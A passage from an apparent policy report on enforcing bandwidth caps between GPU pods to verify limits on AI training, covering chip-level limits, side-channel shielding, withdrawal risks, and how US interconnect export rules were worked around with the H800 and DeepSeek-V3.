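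Its example is a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for the largest current models. Training the model would require at least 480 TB of memory for the weights, gradients and running averages. A rack of the older GB200 chips has 13.5 TB of fast memory, so one copy would fill 36 racks, or 16 if the developer also used the servers' ordinary memory. The developer would have to use pipeline parallelism between racks and send the activations over the capped links.

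Lucid's design adds a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. A pod that holds one part of the model could not then choose to send its activations to the pod that holds the next part. Lucid estimates that the cap and the router together would slow the training at least 350-fold. If the operator could decide which pods each router served, the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold, so auditors would have to assign pods to routers at random and change the assignments regularly. These figures are uncertain because Lucid had the AI model Claude produce the analysis and has not yet built the system.

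Random routing would also burden honest operators, because each turn of a conversation would usually reach a pod without the conversation's KV cache, and that pod would have to recompute it. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens that adds 2,000 per turn would need about 50 times as much prefill work. Lucid considers the most burdensome requirement to be running agents' web searches and programs outside the pods, so that only requests and answers would cross the boundary.

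A stricter cap, such as 1 MB/s, would obstruct ordinary pretraining even without the random router. For most operators, the stricter cap is probably a better trade-off than the router, if they can compress their traffic enough.

### Limits in the chip

The manufacturer builds the fixed set and the adjustable cap into the chip, so neither needs a guard at the data centre. But the parties have to trust the manufacturer and whoever holds the keys that authorise connections. A verifier can study the design, watch the factory and test a sample of finished chips, but cannot see the limit working after delivery. A flaw discovered later may affect every chip of that type.

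Scher and Thiergart describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which is a possible way to add such a limit to existing chips. A secure processor next to the AI chip controls which other chips it may exchange data with. Both sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Somebody would then have to fit it to every chip under the agreement, in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

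| Where the cap sits | Whom the parties must trust | How the verifier inspects it | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | The prover | Compares reported traffic with the threshold | Change the program, possibly unnoticed |
| Network card | The card's manufacturer and anyone who can update its firmware | Checks the signed firmware and opens servers to look for other cards | Load new firmware or replace the card |
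| Device on the cable | The inspectors; each side can supply its own device | Uses cameras, seals and visits | Turn the switch or go around the device, in view of the cameras |
| AI chip | The manufacturer and whoever holds the keys | Reviews the design and factory and tests sample chips | Defeat the chip's protection or obtain other chips |

### Inspecting the building

A cap on the declared cables achieves little if servers have other ways to communicate, such as a hidden wireless card. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how a verifier could detect or block such links. Its defenses are intended for use with network taps, but a cap needs the same protection.

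MIRI assumes that the prover will exploit any gap it can find but wants to avoid being caught. This helps the verifier, which needs to detect only one violation, unlike a defender in ordinary computer security, who has to stop every attack. The verifier can also keep adding detection methods without having to reveal how sensitive they are.

The verifier can also tolerate small leaks. At 5 kb/s, a two-hundredth of the 1 Mb/s cap, sending a model's 70 billion weights would take more than three years. Sending a heavily compressed training update for Llama 3.1 405B, at about 11 GB, would take around 200 days. Sending the smallest LoRA adapter for the same model, at 78 MB, would take only 35 hours, but a cap does little to stop such adapters even without leaks.

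A result from information theory explains why reducing leaks to this level may be feasible. The maximum data rate of any channel is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal walls and electrical filters, and can add noise of its own. To hold a channel with a frequency range of 1 GHz to 1 kb/s, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing metal enclosures already weaken radio signals ten-billionfold, although the result also depends on how strong a transmitter the prover could hide.

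MIRI's example design puts sheet metal around each group of eight racks and between the racks, filters the power cables, and uses sensors to detect signals that should not be there. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers. The estimate comes from three weeks of research and leaves out the cost of guards, inspectors and server downtime.

The choice of eight racks conflicts with the need for small pods. Eight racks of Rubin GPUs could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three days. A pod of four to eight GPUs would take more than six months, but each pod would need its own barrier against hidden links. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs could be divided into about 174 groups of eight racks, 1,400 single racks or 25,000 four-GPU trays. Shielding every tray would be far harder than shielding groups of racks, and MIRI's cost estimate does not cover it.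 A single rack may be the smallest pod that inspectors can realistically secure.

Some inspections are more intrusive than others. Inspectors can test most enclosures from the outside by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal escapes. To find an undeclared network card or disk, they have to open the server, which interrupts its work. They can X-ray components and compare the images with a trusted example, as electronics companies already do to detect counterfeits. They can also take a few parts away and dismantle them completely.

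Random sampling keeps this manageable. To join a secret training run over hidden links, each rack would need at least one altered tray out of its 18. If a government altered one tray in every rack and the inspectors opened 50 trays at random, the chance of choosing at least one altered tray would be

1 − (17/18)⁵⁰ ≈ 94%.

The inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration. MIRI is unsure whether even complete dismantling would reveal hardware that a capable intelligence service had hidden in an ordinary component, though it expects the risk of discovery to deter many attempts.

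The verifier's own equipment needs protection too. MIRI suggests sealing its electronics in transparent resin filled with reflective particles. The particles form a random pattern that the verifier photographs beforehand, so a replacement would be easy to spot. Lucid Computing recommends using ordinary commercial parts from several suppliers, which makes it harder for one manufacturer to hide something in all of them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective as well, because a large secret training run needs many staff, any of whom might report it.

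Governments may refuse the access that all this requires. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises a detailed plan for a US–Chinese slowdown whose supporters say its verification works without trust. Friedman argues that each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. Under a cap, inspectors would not see code or weights, but they would walk through a rival's most important data centres and open some of its servers.

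### Lifting the cap

Inspections are meant to catch secret violations. A government that openly leaves the agreement can expel the inspectors, turn the switches to the fast setting and start training. Scher and Thiergart count the ease of reversing the limit as an advantage, but the easier it is to reverse, the less warning the other parties get.

With current chips, the warning would be short. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, 100,000 Rubin GPUs perform 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, the estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into GPT-5 would take about 26 hours, and 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 17 days. Preparing the run would take more time, but a government that planned to leave could do much of that work in advance. For comparison, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

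The parties could lengthen the delay by removing the fast switches and optical transceivers from the data centres and storing them under joint guard or in another country. A government that withdrew would then have to replace its network before it could train at full speed. But removing the equipment would also make the cap slower to lift by agreement, for example after researchers had found a safe way to train larger models. A separate network for loading new models would have to remain, and inspectors would need to make sure it could not be used for training.

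Limits built into chips give much longer warning. If all of a state's chips came in fixed sets, leaving the agreement would not restore their full speed. The state would have to make or buy new chips, which could take years. However, a state with its own advanced chip industry could start making unrestricted chips soon after it left, while a state that depended on imports could not. China would have good reason to reject permanent limits if American companies could still make chips without them.

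An adjustable cap in the chip could reduce this imbalance if it required digital signatures from both governments before it allowed a higher speed. Neither government could then lift the cap alone, but each could also stop the other from returning to normal operation. Governments would probably be reluctant to give a rival that power over their data centres.

Friedman objects more broadly that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Network caps provide at least a weak reason, because if one government lifts its caps, the others will see it and can lift theirs within hours, leaving the first with a lead of perhaps a few days. If the limits were instead built permanently into the chips, a government that had secretly kept a stock of unrestricted chips could train for months or years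 while the governments that had complied waited for new hardware.

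## What US export limits on interconnect speed achieved

From October 2022 to November 2023, the United States required a licence to export a chip to China if it combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded by selling the same chips with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train one of the best models of its time. The limit was far milder than those proposed for verification, so its failure is weak evidence that a strict cap would fail. But the episode shows how quickly manufacturers and developers adapt when a limit is loose enough to allow it.

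### The 2022 threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip only if it met two tests. The first was a total link speed of 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and all the chip's connections except those to its memory. The second was a computing power score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. The bureau would normally refuse a licence, because it wanted to slow China's development of military supercomputers and AI.

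A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so one with slower links could have any amount of computing power. NVIDIA's A100, whose NVLink connections run at 600 GB/s, was just fast enough to need a licence. In November 2022 the company began selling the A800, the same chip with NVLink reduced to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900 GB/s. Its connection to the rest of the server adds at most another 128 GB/s, for a total of about 528 GB/s, which is still below the limit.

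NVIDIA also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which is important for scientific simulations but matters little for AI. In the formats used for AI training, the H800 was as powerful as the H100, and its score was more than three times the threshold. The table includes the H20, which NVIDIA designed after BIS changed the rule in 2023.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Computing score | NVLink, both directions | Licence needed under the 2022 thresholds | Licence needed under the 2023 thresholds |
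|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

### Why BIS dropped the test

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the two tests. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its computing score was at least 4,800, however slow its links. A score of 1,600 was enough if the chip also had a high performance density, meaning a lot of computing power for its area. For a middle tier of chips, exporters could notify the government in advance instead of applying for a licence. The new thresholds took effect in November 2023 and covered the A800 and H800.

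The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that it removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion for restricting chips because of public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. In the rule, BIS wrote that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". This describes the H800 well, though BIS did not name it there. BIS published no measurements of how much the slower links had hindered training.

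Officials quoted by Export Compliance Daily wanted the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the performance of a restricted one.

One passage in the 2023 document contradicts the rest. A commenter had asked how to calculate the transfer rate, and BIS replied that it was keeping that parameter. But the new thresholds do not include it, and the press release confirms its removal, so the reply is probably a drafting error.

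### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, more than a year after the new rule ended unlicensed sales of the H800. The company trained it on 256 servers with eight H800s each. Inside a server, the slower NVLink gave each GPU 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 GB/s was usable. For traffic to other servers, each GPU had its own 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network card.

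Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek say these cards compensate for the slower NVLink. But NVIDIA's standard H100 servers have the same number of cards at the same speed. The export rule slowed the links inside the server but not the network between servers.

V3 needed that network because it is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between servers throughout every training step. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. If the GPUs had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

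DeepSeek's main remedy was a scheduling method called DualPipe. It feeds batches of text into the pipeline from both ends, so a GPU usually has both a forward pass for one batch and a backward pass for another to work on. As in DeepSeek's inference system, the GPU computes on one batch while the data for the other are in transit. DeepSeek reports that this hides nearly all the communication between experts. DualPipe uses more memory because it keeps two copies of the weights.

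DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. The eight experts that a token uses in each layer could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek made the router choose experts on at most four. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs inside, so the limit halves the worst-case network traffic. Tokens travel to the experts in 8-bit precision and the results return in 16-bit, as they do when the model serves users.

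DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient on the slower NVLink. Tensor parallelism also spreads a model's memory needs over more chips, so the engineers had to save memory in other ways. For example, the GPUs discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them in the backward pass.

The complete training run took 2.788 million GPU hours:

| Stage | GPU hours |
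|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

On 2,048 GPUs, this comes to about 57 days. DeepSeek puts the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model scored 87.1% on MMLU and 61.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 84.4% and 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than ten times as much computation to train.

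### What the slower links cost

DeepSeek has not published a comparison with H100s, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much time it lost to the restriction. Its technical accounts suggest that the direct loss was small.

The best evidence is that when DeepSeek sent tokens to experts, the bottleneck was the network between servers, which the export rule had not touched. A network card brought tokens into a server at 50 GB/s, and NVLink then delivered each token to all its experts there. Each token used eight experts on four servers, an average of two per server, so NVLink had to carry about 100 GB/s. It could carry 160 GB/s, enough for 3.2 experts per server. DeepSeek points out that each token could therefore have used up to 13 experts without extra communication time.

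DeepSeek did give up some computing power to communication. Of the 132 processing units in each H800, 20 only moved data. That is 15% of the chip, equivalent to about 420,000 GPU hours over the whole run, or $850,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. But much of this work was moving data between servers, which an H100 would also have had to do, so the slower NVLink can account for only part of that cost.

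Overall speed is harder to interpret. Each H800 performed between 385 and 432 trillion useful operations per second, depending on the counting method. Meta's H100s each performed about 400 trillion when training Llama. However, DeepSeek did most of its calculations in 8-bit arithmetic, which is in theory twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. The H800s therefore reached only about a fifth of their 8-bit peak. Slower NVLink may explain some of the shortfall, but so may the heavy traffic between experts and the steps that still needed 16-bit arithmetic.

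These figures also leave out the engineers' time. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software, including low-level GPU instructions, and a less skilled company might have lost much more to the slower links.

Limits on the number of chips seem to have troubled DeepSeek more. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 because of unspecified "policy and regulatory constraints". IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

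### The H20

Once export rules no longer limited link speed, NVIDIA designed the H20 for China with the opposite compromise. It has the same 900 GB/s NVLink as the H100 but only 15% of the H100's 16-bit computing power. Its score of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which one of the 2023 rule's lower limits begins, and its performance density is low enough to avoid the others.

The H20 also has more and faster memory than the H100, with 96 GB at 4.0 TB/s compared with 80 GB at 3.4 TB/s. This is why it outperforms the H100 at inference. Somala's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 has 25% less delay between tokens when there are few simultaneous users.

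In 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were waiting for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. Somala and IFP wanted the government to stop such sales, mainly because inference had become important to AI development. The order was also large enough to matter for training, since the chips together had as much 16-bit computing power as about 195,000 H100s and had fast links that made them easier to combine.

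Supporters of the sales often argued that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. BIS had conceded in 2023 that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening. IFP replied that Huawei's best chip had only about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei might have enough parts to make only about a million of its own chips.

IFP also argued that Tencent had already used H20s to train a large model, Hunyuan-Large, but the evidence for this is thin. IFP states in its summary that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, but in the detailed discussion it writes only that Tencent "may have used" them, citing the company's own reports.

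The claim is at least technically plausible. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights per token and trained on about 7 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 2,700 H20s would need about five months. IFP chose 2,700 because a larger cluster would count as a supercomputer, and US rules forbid unlicensed exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. It estimated that training within that limit would have taken Tencent at least four months, and inferred that the company had probably exceeded it. But IFP did not know how long the training had taken. Its comparison with DeepSeek-V3 does not help, because it puts V3's training time at four months, about twice what DeepSeek's figures imply.

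### Interconnect speed in the rules since 2023

Interconnect speed now matters very little in US export rules. The 2023 revision kept a lower threshold from 2022 in a list of less sensitive chips, which mainly restricts exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The list covers chips whose links carry at least 150 GB/s or that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. Every modern data-centre AI chip easily exceeds the second threshold, so it is covered whatever the speed of its links.

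Interconnect speed briefly became more important in April 2025, when the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government gave this instruction directly to the company and did not publish a new general threshold. Later that year, it agreed to license H20 sales.

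In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on somewhat more powerful chips. It began to consider applications to export them to China case by case if a chip's computing score was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB/s. The new policy set no limit on the speed of links between chips.

### A mild limit and a strict one

The 2022 rule reduced the H100's NVLink speed by a factor of 2.25. The verification proposals would not limit the links inside a pod, but they would restrict traffic between pods much more severely. In ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, a pod sends 131 GB/s. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would cut that by a factor of about 130,000, and the original proposal of 1 megabit per second would cut it by a factor of about a million.

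DeepSeek's methods would help little against such a cap. Overlapping communication with computation at best halves the total time, and only when the two take equally long. Restricting each token to four servers saves at most another factor of two, and sending tokens in 8 bits reduces the two-way traffic by a quarter. Together these measures save roughly a factor of five. A developer under a strict cap would need low-communication training, which saves far more but which DeepSeek had no reason to use.

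Where the limit applies also matters. DeepSeek could rely on a fast network between servers because the export rule applied only to the chip's own links. A cap on the links in and out of a pod would remove that option, as long as inspectors had found every connection.

BIS seems to have seen some promise in a stricter limit, since when it dropped the 600 GB/s test, it also suggested the 256-accelerator product with a 1 GB/s external limit. By comparison, 256 GPUs in servers like DeepSeek's have a combined network bandwidth of 12,800 GB/s.

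Designers of a cap should still expect companies to adapt quickly. NVIDIA had a compliant chip on sale within weeks of the 2022 rule, while BIS took a year to revise its thresholds. By then, according to Somala, Chinese companies had stockpiled A800s and H800s. Stockpiling would be less of a problem for a verification agreement, which could cover chips already installed. But developers can change their training software even faster than a manufacturer can change a chip, so the verifier would need the authority to tighten the cap within weeks, without renegotiating the agreement each time.

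Another weakness of the 2022 rule was that it put no limit on the computing power of chips with interconnect speeds below 600 GB/s, so NVIDIA could sell the H800 with the full arithmetic performance of the H100. An agreement that limited a pod's external links but not its total computing power would create a similar incentive to put more computing power in each pod.
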